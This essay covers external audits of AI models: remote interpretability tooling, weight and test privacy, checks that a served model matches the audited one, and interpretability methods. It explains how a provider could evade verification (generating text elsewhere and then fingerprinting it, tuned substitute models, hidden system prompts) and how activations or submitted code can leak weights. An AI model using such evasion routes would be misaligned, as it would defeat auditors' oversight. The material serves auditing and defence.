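The trade-off is that the auditor's Python code can't use a value to decide what to do next, because NNsight records the graph before the value exists. If he wants to patch layer 13 only when patching layer 12 has changed the score, he has to write that choice into the graph as an operation, or wait for the first result and send a second request. He also can't call a library that the graph format doesn't cover. These limits matter little for standard experiments, since NNsight's graphs covered all 217 basic PyTorch operations and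 could include gradients and training loops.

The auditor also has to know the names and shapes of the model's parts. NDIF's users get these by downloading a version of the model without its weights. If the architecture were secret, the developer would instead have to supply a list of points where the auditor is allowed to read and write.

### Current versions run code

These advantages belong to the 2024 design, which NNsight has since moved away from. Version 0.6.2 of NDIF's *nnsight* captures the auditor's Python code and runs it in a separate thread, which waits at each read until the model has produced the value. The developers describe this as "Your code runs directly." In version 0.8.4, from November 2026, users also write ordinary Python and add `remote=True` to run it on NDIF. In a release from the same month, NDIF describes its server software as running "user-submitted intervention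 code".

This is more convenient for researchers, because they can use normal Python and see real values, but it removes the short list of operations that a program could check for the host. By default, the server requires no login and runs submitted code in the same process as the model, next to the weights. NDIF intends these settings for people who run a server for themselves, and tells them to set up authentication before anyone else can reach it. The operator can also give each untrusted request its own process, but NDIF warns that this is "process separation, not a security boundary".

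Code running in the model's process may be able to read the weights and save them as its result. This is harmless if the weights are already public, but with a proprietary model it would defeat the purpose of keeping them private. The 2024 design wasn't built to keep weights secret from its users. It gave them a copy of the weights to work with so that they couldn't alter the shared model, but the copy contains the same information as the original.

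Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described the problem with letting users run arbitrary code when they compared NDIF with Garçon, Anthropic's internal research tool. Garçon lets researchers attach any code to a model, so they can't safely share a copy and each needs their own. The same concern now applies to an NDIF server that runs strangers' code alongside the model.

A developer that wants to use the current software for an audit therefore needs other protection. It can give the auditor a separate copy of the model on a machine with no outside connection, and let results out only through a program that limits their size. Its staff can also read the auditor's code before running it. This is practical for ten lines of patching code, but not for thousands of experiments from an AI agent that chooses each one after seeing the last result. For those, the developer would do better to build a service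 that accepts only graphs, even though it would have to maintain the graph format itself.

### What returned values reveal about the model

Developers have good reason to limit what they return, because someone with enough activations can calculate weights. The hand-worked network shows how. Its first multiplication turns (1, 3) into (−1, 4) and (3, 1) into (5, 4). If a and b are unit A's unknown weights, then

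a + 3b = −1

3a + b = 5

The only solution is a = 2 and b = −1, which are the actual weights. The same two inputs also give unit B's weights, 1 and 1.

An auditor who has enough of the input and output vectors of any matrix multiplication can solve for its weights. A query matrix in the example model takes in vectors of 4,096 numbers, so 4,096 sufficiently different input vectors and their outputs are enough to solve for all 16.8 million of its weights. Five prompts of 1,000 tokens could supply them. Rounding makes the answer approximate, but more tokens would improve it.

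An auditor can also work out a model's width from its output scores, or logits. The example model computes its 128,256 logits from a vector of 4,096 numbers, and 4,096 is its width. However many sets of logits the auditor collects, at most 4,096 of them are independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. He can therefore find the width by counting the independent sets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists this kind of inference among the reasons for a developer to restrict access to logits.

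An *output limit* reduces the risk. Suppose the developer allows one million numbers for the whole audit. The 32,000 results of the patching experiment fit easily, but the numbers needed to solve for a single query matrix don't. If auditors can run arbitrary code, the limit should be in bytes, since code can pack two 16-bit weights into one 32-bit number.

The limit also rules out some legitimate work. To train probes on his own computer, the auditor would need the last token's vector from all 32 layers for 2,000 prompts, which is 262 million numbers. If the host trains the probes instead, it only has to return the probes themselves, about 131,000 numbers, or just their accuracy.

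### What experiments reveal about the auditor

A developer who sees the auditor's prompts could train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the next audit would measure how well the model had learned the test. Bucknall and colleagues mention this problem with OpenAI's o3, whose evaluators used only a "semi-private" set of puzzles from the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI and held back the fully private set. Prompts about weapons or cyberattacks may also contain information that the auditor isn't allowed to share.

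Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things with the roles reversed. There is a *mutual privacy problem* if

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The auditor and the developer each need information that the other wants to hide. In the patching experiment, the auditor needs to know the effect of an internal value that the developer keeps secret. The developer needs to know that the experiment won't copy the weights, and the easiest way to check is to read the experiment's code.

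A measure that protects one side often exposes the other. If the auditor doesn't want the developer to know that he cares about the word "Yes", he can ask for all 128,256 logits and do the subtraction himself, but he then learns more about the model. Petals has a similar tradeoff, because the user's operations stay on his own computer but the activations have to leave the host.

Separating the graph from the prompts would let the developer check the five operations without seeing the text, because the operations' safety depends on what they read and how much they return. But the prompts would still have to reach the developer's GPUs, so the auditor would need either a promise that nobody will log them, like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, or hardware that hides them.

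### On-site work, approved code and secure enclaves

**On-site work** protects the weights because the auditor uses the developer's machines and takes away only what the developer releases. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call it the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". That judgement is already out of date, because METR and Apollo have had staff inside AI companies since the autumn of 2026. However, on-site work does little to hide the tests from the developer.

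**Approved code** lets the auditor work remotely. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* proposes that the owner publish a fake version of its data and model. The auditor writes and tests code on the fake version and sends it to the owner, who reads it, decides whether to run it on the real data and model, and releases the result. OpenMined, which develops software for this, compares this process with the US government's research data centres, where staff review a researcher's code, run it and send on the results. The auditor can ask questions that a fixed API doesn't support. However, the owner reads every question before answering it and can refuse awkward ones, so an auditor should insist on a log of refusals.

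**Secure enclaves** could protect both sides. An enclave is a chip with a private key built in that nobody else knows, and it can produce a hash of the software it is running. For the patching experiment, it could work like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that runs permitted graphs and returns a limited number of values.
2. The enclave reports the hash of its software, and both sides check that it matches the program they agreed on.
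3. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts his prompts and graph, so that only this chip can read them.
4. The enclave runs the experiment and sends the change in the score to the auditor alone.

The hash identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the agreed program runs any code it is sent, the auditor can still make it return the weights. An enclave therefore needs the same restrictions on operations and outputs as an ordinary server. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. For those who don't, OpenMined suggests secure multi-party computation, a software-based alternative. The auditor also needs a separate way to check that the encrypted weights are the ones used to serve customers.

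Tlaie and Farrell recommend combining several protections, including enclaves, confidentiality agreements and *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal less. A little noise would hardly obscure a change of 2.5 in a score, but it could hide an effect of 0.05.

| Arrangement | What protects the weights | What the developer can see of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| On-site work | The developer controls what leaves its premises | Anything that runs on its machines |
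| Submitted graph | Permitted operations and an output limit | The graph, the prompts and the results |
| Approved code | The developer reads the code before running it | The code, and any results it reviews |
| Submitted code on a shared server | Little, without further isolation | The code, the prompts and the results |
| Secure enclave | Encryption and the agreed program | Only what the agreed program releases |

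### Open-weight and proprietary models

The evidence that remote experiments work comes mainly from open-weight models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF, a remote service, mainly to save researchers money and engineering work. They tested remote patching on models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. Communication added a roughly constant delay, and for models with about 3 billion weights or more, NDIF was faster than loading the model onto one's own machine. In their survey, 60.6% of the papers on model internals from February 2023 onwards still studied weak models, which scored under 40% on a standard test of general knowledge.

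*eDIF* (2025) reports a feasibility study of a European service based on NNsight. Participants valued running interventions without their own large computers, and all of them wanted to keep their access. However, bandwidth was limited, and the service lacked built-in support for *dictionary learning*, the method for training sparse autoencoders. An auditor under an output limit would also have difficulty training a sparse autoencoder on such a service, because he couldn't download the activations and train it himself. The study provides evidence about convenience, but it didn't cover a situation where the developer and the auditor hide things from each other.

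The clearest examples on proprietary models come from the developers' own staff, who don't need protection from their employer. Anthropic's researchers had Garçon in 2021 and have since suppressed representations of test awareness in Claude models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say a key limitation of NDIF is its lack of access to closed models, though they think companies could technically offer such a service. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire won't show much about protecting an auditor's secrets, because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

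Bucknall and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing methods of external evaluation did too little to protect the privacy of both parties, especially the evaluator. OpenMined's proposal doesn't show whether an enclave could run patching experiments on a frontier model fast enough to be useful, because its worked example is an audit of a user log.

An auditor can test any of these systems before relying on it. He can ask the developer to load an open model into it. He can then run a set of patching experiments through the system and repeat them on his own copy of the model. If the results differ by more than rounding error, he should find out why before he sends any private prompts.

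## Checking that the inspected model is the deployed model

An auditor's findings apply to the copy of the model they examined. To extend them to the product, the auditor needs separate evidence that the customers' copy has the same weights, that it does the same computation with them, and that a given answer came from that computation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's serving software that stopped it from picking the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Comparing weight files wouldn't have caught the bug, because it didn't change the weights. Even if two test servers match perfectly, the auditor still needs evidence of which server answered a customer.

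### Why honest copies disagree

Two honest copies of a model often produce slightly different numbers because the order of additions affects rounding. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, because the next number above 256 is 258. So

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Kernels usually keep their running sums in 32 bits and round to bfloat16 at the end, so the differences start out much smaller. But if adding the same numbers in two different orders gives 256.99997 and 257.00003, the final rounding turns them into 256 and 258.

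The order in which a GPU adds numbers can depend on other customers' requests in the same batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CoRun* with a kernel that sums rows of four numbers. If the batch contains one row, one of the GPU's processors adds the first two numbers, another adds the last two, and the kernel then adds the two sums. If the batch contains four rows, each processor gets whole rows and adds the numbers one after another. For the row 256, 1, 1, 1, with bfloat16 rounding at every step, splitting the row gives 258 and adding the numbers one after another gives 256. Matrix multiplication and attention kernels also split work differently depending on the batch. A different GPU, number of GPUs or kernel version can also change the order.

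An auditor's recording tool can change the precision too. A capture point like DMI-Lib's makes the model write a value to main memory in its storage format. If a fused kernel would have kept that value in 32 bits for the next step, the capture rounds it first. For example, a query value of 1.005 becomes 1.0078 in bfloat16, and later steps use the rounded number.

Yu and colleagues tested whether DMI-Lib's capture points changed the output of a small Qwen3 model in vLLM. Most of them, including those for the attention values, the heads' outputs, the feed-forward block and the logits, left the output identical to the last bit. Capturing queries or keys changed the output in bfloat16 but not in 32-bit arithmetic. The fused attention kernel made the attention scores and patterns inaccessible. An auditor should repeat this test at their own capture points, including those on the residual stream,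 since another model or compiler version may fuse different steps.

### How much served models vary

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, measured how often vLLM gives exactly the same logits for the same text. They ran an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and a 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 on one GPU, in the default mode and in batch-invariant mode, which is meant to keep the order of additions the same whatever else is in the batch. These are the pairs of runs that matched in every bit, with the same family of attention kernels throughout:

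| What differed between the runs | Llama, default | Llama, batch-invariant | Gemma, default | Gemma, batch-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other requests in the batch | 177 of 296 | 296 of 296 | 70 of 296 | 193 of 296 |
| Size of the prompt chunks | 49 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Generating text or reading it back | 53 of 384 | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Reusing a cached beginning | 3 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

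Batch-invariant mode worked perfectly on Llama but failed in every category on Gemma. Some Gemma layers attend only to nearby tokens, and the kernel used the longest text in the batch to decide whether it needed a mask for this, which also changed how it divided up the work. An auditor therefore can't assume that a mode called "batch-invariant" makes a model reproducible. Qin and colleagues built an engine that matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but they point out that reproducible outputs aren't necessarily correct, since an engine that always returned zeros would also pass.

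Small differences in logits rarely change the next token, but one changed token can alter the rest of an answer, so comparing whole answers is a poor way to identify a model. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated 512-token answers with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first one request at a time and then in changing batches. The two sets of answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but hardly any tokens matched directly after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same prompt, even though it always picked its most likely token.

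Removing the variation slows generation considerably. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode cut throughput by up to 74%. In one example with 32 requests, it increased the time for a generation step from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Their system, which keeps the ordinary kernels but pads every generation batch to the same size, took 32.6 milliseconds. It suits busy servers, because most of the batch is padding when there are few requests.

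Gond and colleagues measured a 24% to 36% loss in throughput when they ran the 8-billion-weight Llama in SGLang's deterministic mode. The loss was larger with mixed traffic. Eleven ordinary requests together generated 931 tokens per second, but when one of them needed a deterministic answer, all eleven had to use the slower kernels and the total fell to about 415. Their alternative generates tokens normally and rechecks only the requests that need deterministic answers.

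A provider is unlikely to accept such losses on all its traffic, but it can run a separate copy in batch-invariant mode for the audit. If a mismatch disappears in this mode, batching probably caused it. Exact comparison still requires the same hardware, kernel versions, number formats and division across GPUs, because the mode doesn't remove discrepancies caused by differences in these. The auditor needs a tolerance when checking the copy that serves customers in the default mode.

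### Comparing the two copies

The comparison can go in this order:

1. Hash the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer files, which define how the model cuts text into tokens.
2. Record and fix the engine version, compiler settings, attention kernels, number formats, and type and number of GPUs.
3. Run the same tokens through both copies, and compare logits and activations at each position.
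4. Repeat the run on copies known to be honest, and set a tolerance from how much they differ.
5. Investigate any difference above the tolerance.

Hashing is fast, since reading the example model's 16 gigabytes at 500 megabytes per second takes 32 seconds. However, a file's hash also changes if someone saves the same weights in another format. Hashing each of the 291 weight arrays separately, together with its name, shape and number type, is better because a mismatch then shows which array differs. If the engine has merged or folded matrices, the auditor has to apply the same conversion to his copy before comparing.

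The files can also match while the running weights differ. For example, vLLM has a setting that rounds a model's weights to 8 bits as it loads them, without changing the files. The auditor should therefore also hash the arrays in GPU memory, and should choose a random number during the check for the provider's server to include in the hash. Otherwise, someone could send back a hash computed months earlier. Even this shows only that the server has the weights, since customers' requests may go to a different server.

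In step 3, both copies should process the same finished text instead of generating their own answers, because a single differing token would make the rest of the comparison meaningless. The honest runs in step 4 should cover the conditions that vary in deployment, such as the batch size, how prompts are split into chunks and, if the provider uses several kinds, the GPU.

Deciding which copies count as honest takes judgement. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in both vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library. The Transformers version differed from the reference about as much as a copy that stored its keys and values in 8 bits, so they left it out of their main set of honest runs. Counting more kinds of copy as honest makes small changes harder to detect. Even without the Transformers runs, they couldn't distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on this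 model using their usual score and 10,000 tokens, because the honest GPUs differed too much. Mixture-of-experts models are probably noisier because a tiny change in the router's numbers can send a token to different experts.

### Setting a tolerance

For activations, the auditor can divide the distance between two vectors by the length of the reference vector. Suppose he makes 200 runs known to use the inspected model and sets the tolerance at each recording point to the largest relative distance seen there. Another such run under the same conditions has a 1 in 201 chance of exceeding the tolerance at any given point. Comparing 2,000 prompts at 32 layers makes 64,000 comparisons, so about 320 would exceed the tolerance by chance. A better method is to reduce each run to one number, such as its largest relative distance at any point, and set the tolerance on that number.

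Generated tokens can serve as evidence too, if both sides know the random seed. Karvonen and colleagues call their version of this test Token-DiFR. The verifier runs the provider's finished text through a trusted copy and gives each token the score

max(ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ) − (ℓ_c + T × g_c)

where ℓᵢ is the trusted copy's logit for token i, T is the temperature, gᵢ is a random number that both sides generate from the seed, and c is the token that the provider returned. The score is zero if the trusted copy would have picked the same token, which happened for over 98% of tokens in their honest runs. At temperature zero, if the trusted copy gives its first choice a logit of 7.30 and the provider's token 7.28, the score is 0.02. Rounding can easily explain a gap of that size, but not a gap of 3.

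The auditor can work out a threshold from their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. In every honest set-up, at most 0.1% of scores were above about 0.15, and the trusted copy's sampling settings would have excluded up to another 0.05% of tokens. If the auditor flags every excluded token and every score above 0.15, he will flag at most about 0.15% of honest tokens. When the provider used 4-bit weights, 1% of scores were above 1.04 and about 0.9% of tokens were excluded, so he would flag at least about 1.9%.

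In a batch of 1,000 tokens, that means an average of 1.5 flags for an honest copy and at least 19 for a 4-bit one. If flags occur independently, the chance of exactly k flags when the average is m is e^(−m) × mᵏ / k!. The auditor can then choose how many flags should raise an alarm:

| Flags needed for an alarm | False alarms in 1,000 honest batches | Misses in 1,000 batches from a 4-bit copy, at most |
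|---|---|---|
| 3 | 191 | Under 0.1 |
| 5 | 19 | Under 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Suppose one batch in 1,000 comes from a 4-bit copy. If the alarm is set at 5 flags, the auditor should expect about 20 alarms per 1,000 batches, 19 of them false. If it is set at 8, the real alarm will probably be the only one. Detecting subtler changes takes more tokens. A copy with 8-bit weights could average as few as 12.5 flags per batch, and an alarm set at 8 could then miss 7% of its batches. Flags may also cluster in one difficult text, so the auditor should spread the tokens over many prompts and check the table against real batches known to come from the inspected model.

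The test can detect a difference but can't identify its cause. Karvonen and colleagues used the temperature-zero version of the test on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens for each. Groq's scores were close to those of the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

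After an alarm, an auditor should therefore start by comparing the token IDs fed to each copy. If they match, the auditor can compare number formats and then look for the first layer where the copies' activations differ by more than the tolerance. A jump in the difference at layer 12 suggests a changed weight or kernel there, while a gradual increase over all 32 layers is more typical of lower precision.

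### Verifying what answered a customer

In the checks described so far, the auditor could choose the text and knew which server he was testing. To check an answer that a customer received, he needs evidence from the time the provider generated that answer.

**Hardware attestation** uses evidence from the chip to check which model is deployed. The secure enclaves proposed for private experiments can also serve customers, and the hash an enclave reports shows whether it is running a program the auditor has reviewed. This program should hash the weights as it loads them and sign each answer together with its prompt. Otherwise, the attestation identifies only the program, which could have loaded any model. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the chip's resistance to tampering and their own review of the software. Signing adds little overhead, but encrypting data as it enters and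 leaves the chip may slow the service, so the provider should measure throughput with and without encryption.

**Activation fingerprints** let a verifier repeat the computation later and compare a small summary of the activations. TOPLOC records the positions and sizes of the 128 largest values in the final hidden layer. Activation-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the activation vector by a random matrix that both sides know and keeps a few numbers. In the hand-worked network, multiplying the activations (0, 4) by the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives a fingerprint of 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. A genuine copy with activations (0, 4.01) gives 3.208, while (5, 4) gives 6.2. The vector (4, 1) also gives 3.2, so a useful fingerprint needs more than one number.

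Fingerprints take up little space. To detect 8-bit storage of keys and values almost perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.312 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.625 when the provider and verifier used the same kind of GPU. At 100 million tokens a day, that is about 31 and 63 megabytes a day. With a noisier model and different GPUs, they needed 7.25 and 32 bytes per token. The verifier also has to run the model on each text it checks, but processing finished text is typically three to five times faster than generating it.

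Sources disagree about how sensitive TOPLOC is. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check hosted models, says TOPLOC detects changes to the model, prompt or precision. Karvonen and colleagues say it misses small changes, such as quantisation, with the single threshold it uses for all models. It did well in their tests when they fitted a threshold to each model, so auditors should fit their own.

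*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a loophole in fingerprinting. A provider could produce an answer in some other way, then run the right model over it and submit genuine fingerprints. These show that the model could have processed the text, but not that it generated it. The provider still has to run the right model, but processing existing text is faster than generating it, so using a cheaper model to generate the answer might save some money. Token-DiFR closes most of this loophole because it also checks how the provider picked each token. With 300 tokens, it distinguished 4-bit copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B from unmodified ones almost perfectly. But the provider has to reveal its sampling method and accept a seed from outside. If the auditor checks only at temperature zero, a dishonest provider could use the right model just for those requests.

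**Substitution tests** need only ordinary access to the service. *From Models to Services* describes *model equality testing*, which compares samples from the service with samples from the reference weights. The test detected a range of alterations with a median success rate of 77.4%, using an average of ten samples per prompt. It is the only defence against dishonest serving in the survey that a customer can use alone.

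*One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes a test based on one-token answers. The verifier asks both a trusted copy and the service the same set of questions many times and records how often each answer comes up. For each question, the verifier measures the difference between the two distributions. If the trusted copy answers "yes" 90% of the time and the service 50%, the difference is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier accepts the provider's claim if the average difference across questions is below a threshold, which comes from comparing samples of the same model with each other and with samples of other models.

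These tests can catch a cheaper model but are less reliable when the substitute is deliberately made to imitate the original. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with a related test that measures the probability the trusted copy assigns to the text. They tuned the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average score matched the original's, and the test then did little better than chance. A substitution test also can't find a change that affects only rare inputs, such as the altered weight of 300 in the hand-worked network. For a closed model, an outsider has no reference weights and can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones.

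**Zero-knowledge proofs** give the strongest guarantee about the calculation. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each calculation, it produces a proof that the output follows from the input and the committed weights. The verifier can check this proof without seeing the weights or trusting the provider, but must trust the mathematics and the proof software. The verifier also needs separate evidence that the committed weights are the ones they audited.

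These proofs are still too slow for ordinary service. *From Models to Services* reports that the zkLLM system handles models with up to 13 billion weights and takes under 15 minutes per proof. Karvonen and colleagues report 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight Llama 2, plus 986 seconds for the commitment. At 803 seconds per token, proving each token of a 2,000-token answer separately would take more than 18 days. A single proof for a pass over the finished text could take far less time, but it would not show how the provider chose the tokens.

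| Method | Reported cost | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Depends on the chip and the service; measure it there | The manufacturer, the chip's physical security and the reviewed software |
| Activation fingerprints | 0.3 to 32 bytes per token, and a second run for each text checked | The trusted copy and the tolerance; that the provider didn't write the text some other way |
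| Substitution tests | About ten samples per prompt | The reference samples; that the provider isn't imitating them |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Under 15 minutes per proof for up to 13 billion weights | The mathematics, the proof software and the link to the audited weights |

For most audits of a cooperative provider, I would choose fingerprints on randomly selected customer requests, because they require few resources and catch small changes. The provider must not know in advance which requests the auditor will check. If the provider sends 5% of requests to another model, a random sample of 59 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one of those. If the provider has a strong reason to cheat, attestation is a useful addition.

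### The same model in a different product

A fingerprint match covers only the model's calculation from input tokens to output, and the provider decides which tokens go in. Suppose the auditor inspected the example model without a system prompt, but the provider adds one to customers' requests that tells the model never to discuss a certain product fault. A fingerprint check on a customer's request would still pass, because it treats the system prompt as part of the input, even though customers get different answers from those in the audit. The auditor should ask for the complete token input of each sampled request and compare its system prompt and template with the ones used in the audit.

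The matched calculation, like the graph, doesn't include filters or tools. After the audit, the provider can switch off a filter, or give an AI agent a tool that sends emails, without changing any weights. Hashing the code of the filters and tools helps if they run on the provider's own servers, but a hash doesn't cover a search engine whose results change every day.

The auditor can check the whole product by opening ordinary customer accounts and sending requests that the provider can't recognise as his. He can then compare the text he receives with the server's record of what the model wrote. If the two differ, something between the model and the customer changed the answer.

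## Turning recorded computation into explanations that can be tested

An auditor who has the full graph, every activation and a copy that matches the deployed model can recompute any answer the model gives, but still can't tell a regulator why the model gave it. The example model's record for a single long prompt contains over a billion numbers, and nothing in it marks which ones mattered.

An explanation is a claim that is shorter than the recorded computation and also predicts cases nobody has run yet. For the hand-worked network with units A and B and non-negative inputs, an explanation might be that the output is half the sum of the inputs whenever the second input is at least twice the first. This correctly predicts 3.5 for the inputs (2, 5). The claim that the output is always half the sum fits (1, 3) and (2, 5) equally well, but it predicts 2 for (3, 1), where the network gives 17.

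Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that one neuron in a large model often represents a mixture of unrelated concepts, probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. This makes single neurons hard to use as units for such claims, so researchers have developed other ways to reduce the record.

### Probes

A probe needs activations from one point in the model and a label for each, such as "test" or "ordinary use". The auditor trains it on some of the prompts and scores it on the rest. The usual linear probe computes

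p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the activation vector, w is a direction found in training, b is an offset and p is the estimated probability of the label. For the example model's residual stream, w has 4,096 numbers. That is more than the 2,000 prompts in the auditor's set, so a linear probe can almost always fit its training prompts perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels at random. Only the score on new prompts is informative.

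A high score on new prompts still doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose the hand-worked network has a third unit, C, which subtracts the second input from the first and applies ReLU. C has a weight of zero in the output, so the output is still 3 × A + 0.5 × B. The auditor wants to know where the network represents whether the first input is larger than the second.

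| Inputs | First larger? | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | Yes | 5 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| (2, 1) | Yes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10.5 |
| (1, 3) | No | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (5, 6) | No | 4 | 11 | 0 | 17.5 |

A probe that returns "yes" when C is above 0.5 is right every time. No cut-off on A does as well, because A is 4 for (5, 6) and only 3 for (2, 1). But if the auditor sets C to 0 on the inputs (3, 1), the probe's result changes to "no" and the model's output stays at 17. Setting A to 0 lowers the output to 2. An auditor who chose a unit by probe accuracy would have picked C, the only unit that doesn't affect the output.

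### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A probe can find only a property that the auditor has thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns its dictionary from a large collection of activation vectors from one point in the model, and the entries are directions called *features*. In a basic version, it computes

f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df

where h is the activation vector, f lists how active each feature is, the columns of D are the features' directions, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimise

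‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (the sum of f)

The first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. The auditor then reads the texts on which each feature is most active and labels the feature.

For example, a model with two dimensions might have a law feature with direction (1, 0), a chemistry feature with direction (0, 1) and an exam feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 × law + 1.6 × chemistry, and it also equals 2 × exam. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a penalty of 2λ instead of 2.8λ, so training favours it. If the text was about chemical safety law, the exam feature gives the auditor the wrong explanation.

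The reconstruction is rarely perfect, either. If the vector is (1.3, 1.5) and the autoencoder returns 2 × exam, the error is (0.1, −0.1). Barez and colleagues also list several defects in the dictionaries, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training is repeated with a different random seed. In *feature absorption*, a narrow feature activates in place of a broad one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might stay at zero on "snake" because a separate snake feature activates instead. An auditor who relied on the broad feature would miss those cases without any warning.

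A *transcoder* is similar in structure to an autoencoder, but it learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. It can therefore stand in for the block's calculation, whereas an autoencoder only reconstructs a value. Its particular weakness is that it may produce the right output by a different method from the block it replaces.

### Circuits

To find a circuit, the auditor needs a behaviour with a numerical score and pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant way. In a much-studied case, GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with about 124 million weights, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The auditor runs an altered prompt, patches in values from the original prompt one component at a time, and keeps the components that restore the score. The result is a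 list of attention heads or other components and the connections between them.

The usual measure is

recovery = (g_patched − g_altered) / (g_original − g_altered)

where g is the score in each run. The 71% in the earlier patching experiment on "Is this a test?" was a recovery of this kind.

Patching every component separately is slow, so many automated methods estimate the effects from gradients. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists slow running times, approximation errors and a dependence on non-zero gradients among the weaknesses of existing methods. The hand-worked network has the last of these problems on the inputs (1, 3). Unit A is −1 before ReLU, where the gradient is zero, so multiplying the gradient by the change from −1 to 5 gives an estimated effect of 0. In the earlier patching experiment, this change raised the output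 by 15.

Newer methods avoid some of this work. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, which extracts a circuit from a single run without patching. It looks for the signals that cause an attention head to attend to a particular token.

Recovery scores can also be misleading. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) cites a finding by Miller and colleagues that scores for the same circuit depend on how the experimenter disables the rest of the model. For instance, setting a component to zero is a different test from giving it a value from another prompt. The paper also cites Makelov and colleagues, who showed that patching a direction can affect the output through a normally dormant pathway. The patch then appears to confirm an explanation of something the model doesn't ordinarily do.

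### How an attribution graph is made

An attribution graph combines features with a circuit for one prompt. It shows which features were active, how much each one influenced the others, and how they led to a particular output token. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already built feature graphs for GPT-2 Small. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method for larger models, in these steps:

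1. They train a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the feed-forward blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one.
2. They run the original model on one prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation scales. The graph treats these as fixed.
3. They compare each feed-forward output with the transcoder's version and put the difference into an *error node*.
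4. They compute the direct influence of each feature, input token and error node on later features and on the output logits.
5. They prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.
6. They group similar features and label the groups.

For step 1, let x(l) be the residual stream at layer l and a(l) the activations of that layer's features. The transcoder computes

a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

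ŷ(l) = D(1, l) a(1) + D(2, l) a(2) + … + D(l, l) a(l)

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. D(k, l) holds what the features of layer k write to layer l. ŷ(l) is the estimate of layer l's feed-forward output.

Fixing the attention patterns and scales makes step 4 simple. Between one feature and the next, the calculation then consists only of additions and multiplications by constants. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

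influence = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up all the direct paths between them. The target's value before its threshold is exactly the sum of the influences on it.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads through features that promote the word's first letter to features for saying "DAG". With invented numbers, the influences on one "say DAG" feature might be:

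| Source | Activation | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of "Digital" | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| First letter of "Analytics" | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| First letter of "Group" | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 |
| **Total** | | | **5.0** |

Here 8% of the total comes from the error node. No edges lead into error nodes, so the auditor can't trace that 8% any further back.

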